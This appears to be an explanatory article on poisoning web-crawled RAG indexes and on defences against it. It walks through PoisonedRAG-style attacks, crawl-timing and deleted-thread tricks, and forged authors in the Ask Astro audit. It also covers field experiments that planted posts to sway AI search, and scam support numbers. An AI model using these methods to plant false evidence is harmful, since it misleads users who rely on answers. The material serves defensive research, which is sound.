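# Trust scores, cross-checking and review for RAG indexes built by web crawlers

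## What is a crawler-fed RAG index, and what does it mean to poison one?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question, rather than from its training alone. This lets it use information newer than its training data, because the store of documents can be updated every day without retraining the model. The most familiar use is web search, where a system finds relevant pages and a model condenses them into a short answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives Bing Chat, Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT search as examples.

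Many RAG systems rely on a crawler, a program that visits web pages on a schedule and copies their content. The copies go into an index, the searchable store from which the system fetches its evidence. Few operators can read every page before it is indexed, so anyone who can publish a page the crawler visits may be able to influence the system's answers. In corpus poisoning, an attacker places or alters documents in the index so that the system gives the answers the attacker wants. Operators have three broad defences. They can score how far they trust each source, require several documents to agree before the system answers, or hold crawled pages for checks or approval before indexing them.

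### How a web page becomes an answer

In an invented example, a city runs a health assistant whose crawler visits four sources: a government site, a newspaper, a clinic's blog and a public forum where anybody can open an account. A resident asks when the free vaccination programme ends. The right answer, posted on the government site, is 30 June.

The system builds its index well before anyone asks a question. The crawler fetches the city's vaccination notice, and cleaning software strips out the menus, adverts and footers. A splitter then cuts the remaining text into passages, often about a paragraph each. For one experiment in *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) cut a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. Splitting lets the system fetch only the paragraph that contains the date, but it also separates that paragraph from the rest of the page. Unless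 the developer records where each passage came from, the index stores a forum post and a line from the official notice in the same way.

Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages about similar things get similar vectors. When the resident's question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, and a component called the retriever ranks the passages by how close they are to it. Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, write this step as

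$$D_k(q) = \text{Top-}k_{d \in D}\ \{\mathrm{sim}(E(q), E(d))\}$$

where $q$ is the question, $D$ the collection of documents, $E$ the embedding model and sim a measure of similarity, usually the dot product of the two vectors or the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever returns only the best $k$ passages, and $k$ is small: 5 and 10 are common in experiments. The answering model receives the question together with those passages and writes the reply. Production systems often insert a reranker before this last step. It is a slower model that processes the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the list, and Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, treat it as a normal part of the pipeline.

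The formula has no term for truth or authorship. Similarity measures whether a passage is about the end of the vaccination programme, so a passage that gives the date as 30 June will score almost the same as one that gives 31 August.

### Poisoning, planted instructions and honest mistakes

Suppose someone posts on the forum that the city has extended the programme to 31 August. The crawler copies the post, the retriever returns it, and the assistant gives residents the August date. Those who turn up in July find the programme closed.

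That is corpus poisoning in the narrow sense, where the planted text serves as false evidence. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) separates it from two other attacks that also use planted documents. In prompt injection, the document contains instructions, and the attack succeeds if the model follows them instead of the user's request. In a backdoor attack, the document has no effect until a particular trigger appears in the question. Usage varies. The *RAG Poisoning* entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit, covers planted instructions as well as false information. The distinction between false evidence and instructions matters for defence because a filter that looks for commands addressed to a model will not flag a plain sentence about an August deadline.

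Poisoning an index also differs from poisoning a model's training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes control over training data from control over resources, such as web pages, that a system takes in while it runs. An attacker on the forum needs only the second kind of control. The attack leaves the model unchanged, so an operator who finds the planted passages can delete them without retraining.

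Honest errors can lead to the same kind of wrong answer as an attack. Xiang and colleagues mention the Google AI Overview that suggested putting glue on pizza, which they trace to unreliable content on indexed pages. In the vaccination case, the clinic's blog might still show last year's closing date. A trust score or a cross-check may catch both the stale date and the forum lie, since neither method depends on motive. But an attacker can tailor a page to rank highly for the resident's question, which nobody has done with the stale blog post.

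### The two conditions

To change an answer, a planted passage must be among the $k$ passages the retriever returns, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition. It must also lead the answering model to give the attacker's answer, which they call the generation condition. For the generation condition, they require the passage to produce the false answer when it is the only context the model has.

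In tests on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answered from Wikipedia, texts built to meet both conditions produced the attacker's answer for 97% of questions. Texts that matched the question but contained no false answer filled all of the top five places but succeeded on only 3%. Plain false statements, with nothing added to raise their ranking, took about half of the places and succeeded on 69%.

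How much special preparation a false statement needs depends on the question. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one article, plain false statements on the right topic took 99% of the places and succeeded every time. People with no skill at manipulating retrievers might therefore also attack the health assistant.

### Five texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* appeared in February 2024 and became the standard demonstration of the attack, and later researchers test their defences on its released passages. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three collections and had GPT-4 propose a wrong answer to each. They added five texts per question to the index for that collection. The indexes held 2.7 million passages for Natural Questions, 5.2 million for HotpotQA and 8.8 million for MS MARCO, a collection drawn from Bing's web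 search. In the main setting, the attacker could neither see the index nor query the retriever or the answering model.

The test covered eight answering models, which were PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna. Attack success ranged from 88% to 99% and exceeded 90% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and collection. Without an attack, the same set-up with PaLM 2 answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

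Five texts in 2.7 million is fewer than two in a million, yet on Natural Questions planted texts made up 96% of what the retriever returned. A large index offers little protection because the retriever takes only the few passages closest to the question, so a planted text competes only with other passages on the same narrow subject. The city's index might hold two million passages, of which perhaps six mention when the vaccination programme ends. Adding another million passages about bus timetables would not push a forum post out of the top five. Even in the Wikipedia index of 21 million passages, the attack succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time.

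Fetching more passages gives only limited protection. With $k$ raised to 50, planted texts could fill at most a tenth of the context, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. Xiang and colleagues suggest a possible explanation by dividing retrieved passages into useful, noisy (harmless but unhelpful) and malicious ones. If most of the extra 45 passages are noisy, the five malicious ones may still outnumber the useful ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person relying only on the passages could not answer reliably in that case.

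An operator who spot-checked the health assistant with everyday questions would probably not notice the attack. Across 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the planted texts appeared in the results for 0.3% and changed none of the answers.

### How far the 2024 figures still hold

That experiment used old models and a minimal pipeline, and the same attack succeeded less often in later tests. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used the released passages, again five per question, but retrieved ten passages instead of five. The success rate fell to between 23% and 40% on GPT-4o. It was still 77% to 87% on Llama-2-13B, one of the original models, so retrieving more passages explains only a small part of the drop, and the answering model matters a good deal.

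Rerankers also reduce the success of poisoning attacks. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured a 72.6% attack success rate on Natural Questions with Llama3-8B. The rate fell to between 32% and 35% when they added rerankers trained only on clean documents and a step that cancels the advantage of echoing the question. Nie and colleagues found that splitting pages into smaller passages also weakens older attacks, because it scatters the planted material across several passages. Splitting should matter less for short texts, such as the false claims in *PoisonedRAG*, which ran to about thirty words. Yang's and Nie's teams both went on to build attacks that did much better against reranking, so an operator cannot rely on it to stop an attacker who expects it.

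Newer attacks have also regained much of the lost effectiveness. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) allowed the attacker a single document of at most 100 words and tested only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. On GPT-5.5, one text in the *PoisonedRAG* style succeeded on 30% to 46% of questions, depending on the collection. The strongest attack tested, which presented the false answer as a recent update, succeeded on 69% to 91%. The paper suggests that a model has trouble rejecting such a claim from memory because the facts might have changed.

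This is a problem for the health assistant. Benchmark questions mostly cover facts in a large model's training data, but the closing date of one city's vaccination programme is not one of them, and an extension to August is plausible.

### Measuring an attack

All these percentages are attack success rates, meaning the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Most researchers compute the rate by string matching, which checks whether the false answer appears anywhere in the reply. Zou and colleagues also read the replies themselves and found modest differences between the two methods. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the rate was 97% by string matching and 92% by hand.

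String matching can even score a good answer as a successful attack. If the assistant replies that a forum post mentions 31 August but the city's notice gives 30 June, the reply counts as a success because it contains the false date. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and used no defence. The false answer appeared in 60 replies, but a second language model classified only 35 as endorsing it and 9 as unclear. They also ran every question with and without the planted passage, to separate errors the attack caused from errors the system would have made anyway. A success rate from string matching is best read as an upper estimate, particularly for systems that discuss conflicting evidence in their replies.

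Clean accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly when nobody is attacking it. It shows how much a defence harms normal use. Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient or conflicting, and it has to be counted separately. An assistant that always abstained would reduce both its attack success rate and its clean accuracy to zero, and residents couldn't use it to find the closing date. Even a sensible abstention inconveniences the resident, who then has to ring the clinic.

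### Where the three defences act

An ingestion gate is the set of checks a crawled page must pass before it enters the index. If the gate holds back the forum post about August, the post can meet neither the retrieval condition nor the generation condition. A trust score applies to a source, which may be a whole domain, a section of a site or a single account. A low score can affect the retrieval condition by ranking the forum's passages below the government notice and the newspaper. It can also reduce the weight of any forum passages that are still retrieved when the system generates an answer. Requiring agreement between documents works after retrieval and targets the generation condition. The August post may reach the top five, but the assistant does not repeat its date unless enough other documents support it.

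Research has concentrated on the later steps. Tran and colleagues sort defences into four stages, all of which come after a document has entered the index: retrieval, reranking, generation and tracing a bad answer back to its source. All five defences that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested also assume that the planted document is already in the index. One reason for this emphasis, according to Jiao and colleagues, is that checking the trustworthiness of every document beforehand is impractical when a corpus is large or constantly updated. That objection is strong for a search engine that indexes the open web, but weaker for an assistant with four sources, whose operator could index the government site automatically and hold only the forum's new pages for a closer look.

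## How does planted content reach indexes and answers in practice?

The laboratory tests began with the planted passages already in the index. On the open web, an attacker must first get text onto a page that the crawler visits and keep it there until the crawler copies it. The text must then remain usable after cleaning and splitting, and be retrieved when somebody asks a relevant question. Any of these steps can fail, so a laboratory success rate is a poor guide to how often real attempts work.

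### Timing the crawl

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get chosen material into the huge web collections that developers use to train models. In split-view poisoning, a page changes after somebody has vetted it, so later visitors download something the vetter never saw. In front-running, an attacker posts content just before a scheduled snapshot. The snapshot keeps the content even if moderators remove it from the live page minutes later.

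Split-view poisoning works on image datasets such as LAION-400M because they are lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone who wants the pictures has to fetch them from the original sites. Domain registrations lapse, and whoever buys a lapsed domain can serve new pictures from the old addresses. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or in a similar collection called COYO-700M, for $60 a year. That is a small share, but when Carlini and colleagues altered only 1,000 of LAION's roughly 400 million images in a local test, the resulting model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and answered every image request with an error message. They logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

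For front-running, Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its entire text on a predictable schedule. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but about 32% of reversions took more than an hour, and the team could usually predict when the snapshot would reach an article to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into the snapshot's copies of 6.5% of English articles, and of 0.95% to 25.3% of articles in other languages. They calculated these figures from edit histories, without making any edits, and expected account bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below them.

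They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the domain trick and found none. In the dataset they checked most closely, the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing adverts. The figures are also out of date because six of the datasets now come with digital fingerprints of their images, which expose any later change.

Both methods also work against a RAG index. An attacker who poisons training data has to control some fraction of the whole collection, but a single page on the right subject may be enough to change one answer from a RAG system. If the clinic in the vaccination example closed and let its domain lapse, the new owner could publish the August date at an address the crawler already visits. A forum post could go up shortly before the nightly crawl and be removed by morning, leaving its copy in the index.

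The security firm Trail of Bits found this second weakness in working software in 2024. Its report, *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, covers an open-source RAG chatbot that gives technical support to users of Astronomer, a tool for managing scheduled data-processing jobs. Ask Astro collects official documentation, the company's blog, user-contributed code, public GitHub bug reports and threads from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Its code had no step for removing a document from the index after the original disappeared. Somebody who knew the collection schedule could use several false accounts to stage a discussion thread before a run and delete it afterwards. The chatbot would keep using the thread, but forum moderators could no longer see it. The auditors rated only this one of their four findings as high severity.

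### Forged authors and equal weight

Once a document was in Ask Astro's index, the system had few ways to assess its reliability. It gave forum discussions, comments on bug reports and user-submitted code the same weight as the official documentation. The only exception was that the software skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower.

Looking for usernames that belong to the vendor would not reliably restore the difference, as the audit's second finding shows. Ask Astro joined each bug report and its comments into one long string, with the author's name as ordinary text inside it. A commenter could therefore write something that, once processed, looked like a separate thread by an official author. A bug in the cleaning step also allowed a commenter to remove earlier parts of the discussion from the indexed copy. Trail of Bits classed this as split-view poisoning, although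 the page itself need not change. The answering model receives a different version of the discussion from the one people read on GitHub. The auditors rated the severity as low, but the finding matters for any system that infers trust from a name in the text. The health assistant would have the same problem if it recognised city staff on the forum by the signature at the bottom of a post.

The other two findings had less to do with false answers. A flaw in the software library that connects to the database could have exposed private documents if a company kept its public and internal collections in the same installation. A user could also manipulate the step that rewords questions, which would raise costs without changing the answers.

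Developers have fixed the forged-thread problem in Ask Astro and the flaw in the database library. Trail of Bits reported no fix for the deleted-thread problem, which it attributed mainly to Ask Astro's role as a reference implementation. Such a project would understandably lack the moderation a production system needs. But the flaw could spread, since the auditors expected many new RAG developers to start from this design.

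Trail of Bits' main recommendation was to promptly and automatically delete a page's copy from the index when a moderator deletes the page, and to update the index when a source changes in other ways. The auditors thought this would not be enough, because forum moderators may have different aims from the people who run the chatbot. They therefore also wanted staff to review the index continually for false or irrelevant material and to log their actions in each document's provenance, the record of its origin and handling. They advised developers to test every text-processing step with simulated attacks. The audit established that these weaknesses existed, but Trail of Bits did not report that anyone had exploited them.

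### Where a post has to appear

A public AI search service is harder for an attacker to influence than Ask Astro was, because it draws on a large part of the web and nobody outside the company knows which pages it will pick. Two studies from 2026 found that the choice is more predictable than it seems.

In March 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten AI search platforms and collected 17,211 citations. Each platform's 20 most-cited sites accounted for between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Wenxin) of its citations. On average, about 13 of those 20 sites let ordinary users publish. The team then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing sites. The barriers to both were low or moderate at 15 sites, and review took minutes or caused no visible delay at 18. Reddit was among the harder sites because new users must build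 up a reputation score and many of its communities delete posts freely.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied systems that split a question into many web searches and write a report from the results. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and the same pages recurred for different questions. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 separate questions. An attacker could therefore add a comment to a page the system already uses instead of trying to get a new page noticed.

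Attackers gain very little by posting on sites that the platforms rarely or never cite. Liu and colleagues wrote matched pairs of articles about five obscure travel destinations and put one of each pair on a site the platforms often cite and the other on a site they rarely or never cite. The often-cited site produced the first visible effect every time. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 posts before any platform picked one up, and none of the 40 posts on the team's own WordPress site was cited within a week.

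The systems also differ in how often they cite user-generated pages. Zhang and colleagues found that these pages made up 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% (three of 748) in those from OpenAI's Deep Research. A low citation count is only weak evidence of safety, because planted text could influence an answer that does not cite it, and outsiders cannot see which pages these two products retrieve. The subject also matters. On weight-loss supplements, the three open systems found almost no recurring user pages, and the researchers suggest that health authorities' websites dominate those results. A question about a vaccination programme might be similarly protected on a general search service, but the city's assistant has only four sources, and one of them is a forum.

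### How often planted text reached the answer

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on live commercial services, using harmless subjects they had made up. For the largest test, they invented ten topics, including a soymilk shop and a television show, and published three posts about each. The posts went on YouTube and two Chinese sites, Sohu and CSDN, which had worked best in an earlier round. Every post contained made-up names or figures that the team could recognise if they reappeared. For seven days, the researchers asked all ten platforms three questions a day about each topic, which gave 2,100 answers. Of these, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated an invented detail. Results varied widely by topic:

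| Invented topic | Answers citing a planted post | Answers repeating an invented detail | Platforms that cited a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography project | 58.1% | 56.2% | 8 of 10 |
| Snack shop | 51.0% | 47.6% | 7 of 10 |
| Abstract concept | 36.2% | 34.8% | 6 of 10 |
| Bookstore | 36.2% | 31.9% | 5 of 10 |
| Soymilk shop | 35.2% | 30.5% | 5 of 10 |
| Theme park | 32.4% | 28.1% | 5 of 10 |
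| TV show | 29.5% | 24.3% | 6 of 10 |
| Toy | 22.9% | 17.6% | 4 of 10 |
| Smart-home device | 22.4% | 16.7% | 3 of 10 |
| Aroma storage box | 0% | 0% | 0 of 10 |

The nine successful topics all received their first citation within two days. The storage box failed completely, apparently because the platforms misread its name or rewrote it as something else and so never selected the planted pages. In *PoisonedRAG*'s terms, it failed the retrieval condition, so the result doesn't show whether the models would have doubted the claims. DeepSeek cited none of the thirty posts.

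The rates for individual platforms come from the earlier round, in which the team published 27 articles on three topics across nine sites. Over the full week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated an invented detail. The rates below start from the day a platform first cited an article about one of the topics, a fictitious engineering method called the Cactus Gravity Protocol. They are higher than the weekly averages because they leave out the time before the platform found the article.

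| Platform | Answers counted | Citing a planted article | Repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| Qwen | 0 | never cited | – |
| DeepSeek | 0 | never cited | – |

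A platform can cite a planted article without the article changing its answer. Perplexity cited the articles in 13 of 35 answers without repeating any invented details. A repeated detail also doesn't prove that the platform presented it as true, which is why string matching gives an upper estimate in laboratory tests.

The invented topics also made the task easier because no other page on the web discussed them. In the same round, the team planted articles on a question people already argue about, whether AI will replace junior programmers. After the first citation, 18.8% of answers cited these articles and 3.5% repeated an invented detail, compared with 62.9% and 32.2% for the fictitious method. Only three of the ten platforms cited the programmer articles. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics differed in more ways than the amount of existing coverage. Still, the resident's question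 about the closing date looks more like the programmer question than the soymilk shop, since the government site has already published an answer, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to it.

Publishing more posts led to more citations, with diminishing returns. Citations rose from 24 for a topic with one post on Sohu to 128 for a topic with twenty. Each quantity was tested on a different invented topic, so some of the increase may have come from the topics themselves.

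The team deleted all 27 articles after the eleventh day and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao still cited the deleted material on each of those days, and several other platforms continued to cite it at a low level. Large commercial services can therefore have a problem similar to the deleted-thread problem that Trail of Bits found in Ask Astro's code, though outsiders cannot tell whether the cause is an old index entry, a cached page or something else.

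Zhang and colleagues used a simulation to measure the effect of comments on existing pages, because they considered it unethical to post false material on the live web. Their software added text to the search results returned to the three open systems. In the first test, it added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search engine's short summary of a single page. This text reached the system in 57% to 76% of runs. The invented name appeared in 22% to 37% of all reports, and in 38% to 51% of reports from runs where the text reached the system. The main obstacle was therefore getting the page retrieved at all. In a second test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads. The planted text made up at most 4% of what the system retrieved, yet the name appeared in 30% to 53% of reports from runs where the text reached the system.

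Some subjects were harder to influence. An invented cryptocurrency got into no more than 30% of exposed reports on any system, and none on STORM. The researchers guess that the answering model is less likely to accept an unknown currency than an unknown roadside-assistance firm. All these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current one might behave differently. The simulation also assumed that the comment would survive moderation. After 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* brought the work wider attention in June 2026, a Reddit spokesperson replied that the company had spent two decades fighting spam and coordinated manipulation. According to Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams*, Reddit had also recently begun asking suspicious automated accounts for verification.

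Some moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements confirmed that people were already attempting such manipulation, and one community changed its moderation. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions adapted from similar forums through Co-STORM, with a non-existent supplement as the planted product. The planted text reached the system for 21.5% of the questions, and 10% of the reports mentioned the supplement. These rates are well below those for their other topics, which the researchers attribute to the greater variety of the questions.

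### Paid placement and scams

Companies already sell this kind of influence as generative engine optimization, the practice of getting a client's material into AI answers. Much of this is ordinary marketing. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers and bought the cheapest option from one of them for $14, supplying a fabricated research topic. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had placed 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated details that no platform had given before the purchase. This single purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often it does.

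Fraudsters use the same route to spread fake customer-support numbers. In September 2026, the security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz described automated campaigns aimed at ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. Callers who want to cancel a flight reach a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than the official fees. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the researchers' detection system found active attacks on 374 well-known brands, mostly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Thousands of new posts appeared every day, some on government and university websites. An operator who trusted every page on those domains would have indexed the posts. Even after posts were removed, the AI systems continued to draw on archived copies.

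Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were out of scope for its bug bounty programme. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. They do vary, which is a good reason to ask the same question many times and report a rate, as Liu's team did, but a documented scam number can still do harm.

Aurascape, an AI security company, has separately reported scam support numbers in Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, according to Gizmodo. Fake shops also appear in chatbot answers. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy some 151 brands and whether those brands had regional websites. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Answers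 that included a risky site recommended it 57% of the time and warned the shopper away 9% of the time. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that Ask Silver, which runs a scam-checking service, had found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers some months earlier.

Security vendors and scam-checking services have an incentive to report alarming results, although there is little doubt that the scams exist. It is less clear what the shop figures measure. Podqi counted imitation shops, revived versions of defunct shops and sellers of knock-offs. Such sites existed before chatbots, and many may have been built to catch people using ordinary search engines. A chatbot that recommends one has failed its user, but that doesn't mean anyone tried to poison its answers.

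### Failed attacks and private indexes

Scam reports contain almost no information about failed attempts, because a post that never reaches an answer produces no victim or screenshot for investigators to find. The count of 374 brands measures how many were targeted, not what share of the thousands of daily posts influenced a reply. Podqi's percentages are shares of answers, so they give some indication of a shopper's risk but not of how often fraudsters succeed.

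Liu's team did count their failures, but to avoid harm they excluded health, finance and politics, where platforms might filter more strictly and attackers might try harder. They used new accounts, without the fake engagement that a commercial operation might buy. Their rates could therefore be too high for a well-covered medical question and too low for a determined attacker, and we can't tell from their data which error is larger.

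Even less is known about private company indexes. Trail of Bits could examine Ask Astro because its code is public, and Zhang's team could place text in front of three systems because those are open source. Nobody has published comparable field measurements for the assistants that businesses run on their own documents, and a company that discovered a poisoned answer would have little reason to announce it. Zhang and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot write to a proprietary or curated collection, which rules out the simplest attacks, but Trail of Bits argues that many RAG collections are far smaller than the datasets Carlini studied, which makes them easier to poison. Which matters more depends on how many of the sources accept text from strangers. For the city's assistant, those are the forum and any comment sections the crawler copies from the newspaper or the clinic's blog.

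## How is a trust score assigned, and how does it change what is retrieved?

A trust score sets how much weight a source's documents receive, so the operator has to decide what counts as a source before assigning scores.

### Domain, section, account or author

The domain is the easiest unit to score, because the crawler knows which domain it fetched a page from and nobody can change that by editing the text. But a domain score treats everything on the site as equally good. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, say this is rarely, perhaps never, true. Low-quality sites often reprint sound stories from news agencies, for example, so a domain score can be too harsh as well as too generous.

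Domain scores work worst on sites where strangers can publish. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) judged 1,000 sites by hand and found 22 that hosted personal web pages. They could not rate any of these sites as good or bad as a whole because too many different people wrote the pages.

Scoring each section of a site separately avoids much of this. A newspaper's staff reports and its readers' blogs usually have different addresses, so the operator can give them different scores. On a forum, it is more useful to score each account, since a nurse whose identity the forum has verified deserves more trust than a stranger. New accounts have to start with a low score, because an attacker who loses one can open another for free. Author names help only if the site verifies them. A name that the system reads from the text is weak evidence, as Trail of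 Bits showed with its forged discussion threads.

### Tiers and links

The easiest way to assign scores is by type of source, with one number for government sites, another for newspapers and a lower one for blogs. RAGShield, which checks documents as they enter an index, also sorts sources into tiers. How hard a tier is to fake depends on how the source's type is decided. If the operator works from a list of known domains, an attacker has to get text onto one of them, but if the software reads the type from a label on the page, the attacker can write a label that puts the page in a higher tier.

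Nobody can classify the whole web by hand, so Gyöngyi and colleagues designed TrustRank to stretch a few human judgements across many sites. It relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Experts pick a seed set of good sites, and trust then flows along the links from those sites to others. Each site divides its trust equally among the sites it links to, on the theory that people who add hundreds of links choose each one less carefully. If one seed with a score of 1 links to two sites and another links to three, a site that both of them link to receives 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. Trust also shrinks with every step away from the seeds. The full calculation repeats the update

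$$t \leftarrow \alpha\,T\,t + (1-\alpha)\,d$$

where $t$ holds the score of every site and $T$ records how each site divides its trust among its links. The vector $d$ gives the good seeds equal shares and every other site zero, and $\alpha$, which controls the shrinking, was 0.85. PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance, uses the same formula but gives every page an equal share in $d$.

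Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had crawled by August 2003. To find seeds, they ranked sites by how much of the web a reader could reach from them by following links. They took the top 25,000, dropped those missing from the major web directories, examined 1,250 of the rest by hand and kept 178. They sorted all the sites into 20 bands by score and checked a sample from each. The top five TrustRank bands contained almost no spam, whereas spam made up nearly 20% of the second-highest PageRank band.

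To fake this kind of trust, an attacker needs links from trusted sites. Posting a link on a good site's unmoderated message board takes almost no effort. A honey pot takes more work. It is a useful page, such as a copy of some software documentation, that attracts honest links and passes trust on to spam through hidden links. Spammers had also copied an entire web directory, and many such clones ranked near the top of the researchers' first list of possible seeds.

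TrustRank was built to find sites that try to deceive search engines, not false statements, so a respectable clinic's blog would score well even if it still showed last year's closing date. The method is also of little use for an assistant with four sources, because the operator can judge all four in an afternoon.

### Human ratings of news sites

For newspapers, an operator can use another organisation's ratings. The company NewsGuard rates news sites on nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, NewsGuard classes a site that scores below 60 out of 100 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check, a similar website, uses a ten-point scale on which higher numbers mean less factual reporting.

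Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings, which together covered 11,520 domains. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They then used statistics to estimate the missing ratings and combined all the sets except NewsGuard's into one scale from 0 to 1. Reuters scored 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Infowars 0.05.

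The raters agreed more on how sites ranked than on their exact scores. One team of fact-checkers scored 80% of its sites below 0.60, while Ad Fontes Media, another rater, scored only 29% of its sites that low. Much of that gap exists because the fact-checkers had rated mostly poor sites and Ad Fontes mostly good ones. Even so, an operator can't apply one list's cut-off to another. Experts also disagree sharply about some outlets. Common Dreams, for example, received 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

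Faking a good rating is hard, since the attacker has to run a site that passes for a decent newspaper until a rater reviews it. It would be easier to publish on a site that already has a good rating. Coverage is a bigger problem for most operators, because a list of news sites is unlikely to include the clinic's blog or the forum. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) also describes the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

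### Age, ownership and corrections

A domain's age is useful in a trust score only if the count restarts whenever the domain changes hands. A registration can't be backdated, but anyone can buy an old domain after its registration lapses, as Carlini and colleagues did in their experiments with image datasets.

Ownership is a better signal, provided the operator checks it somewhere other than the site itself. An impostor can easily add a logo and an "About us" page, but would find it much harder to get a false web address printed on the health department's letters. Gyöngyi and colleagues accepted a seed site only if a clearly identifiable authority, such as a government body, a university or a company, controlled its contents, because they expected such sites to be less likely to deteriorate.

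Past corrections show that somebody at the source checks its work. Counting them against the source is a mistake, because it gives newspapers that hide their errors a better score than those that admit them. An operator could instead log how often each source gave a wrong date and how quickly the source corrected it. The log would take months to become useful, and a patient attacker could publish accurate information until they wanted to plant something false. Other methods estimate a source's reliability from how often it agrees with other sources, so they don't require known correct answers.

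RAND's *Data Provenance* lists further signals for scoring sources and documents, including citation counts, institutional affiliation and topical match. Topical match is a bad choice against poisoning, because attackers write planted passages to match the question, and rewarding the match would raise those passages' trust scores.

### Multiplying similarity by trust

In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested perhaps the simplest way to use such scores. They gave each type of source a fixed number, which they call a prior. They chose the values by judgement and do not claim these are the best values.

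| Type of source | Prior | In the vaccination example |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 | – |
| Government | 0.90 | City's notice |
| Established news | 0.75 | Newspaper |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 | – |
| Blog | 0.50 | Clinic's blog |
| User-generated | 0.40 | Forum |
| Unknown | 0.35 | – |
| AI-generated | 0.30 | – |

The ranking rule multiplies similarity by the prior:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \times \lambda(s_d)$$

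Here $q$ is the question, $d$ the document, $s_d$ its type of source and $\lambda$ the prior. The system first fetches the $3k$ most similar documents, then applies the rule and keeps the best $k$. With $k$ set to 5, it chooses from 15 candidates. It needs the larger pool because reordering five documents would leave the answering model with the same five.

The test collection held 120 health documents. Ten were planted with false or misleading medical claims, written to be close to the test questions, and marked as user-generated or AI-generated. The researchers asked ten questions on subjects such as vaccine safety and drug interactions. The share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48% to 72%, and a relevant document now came first for every question.

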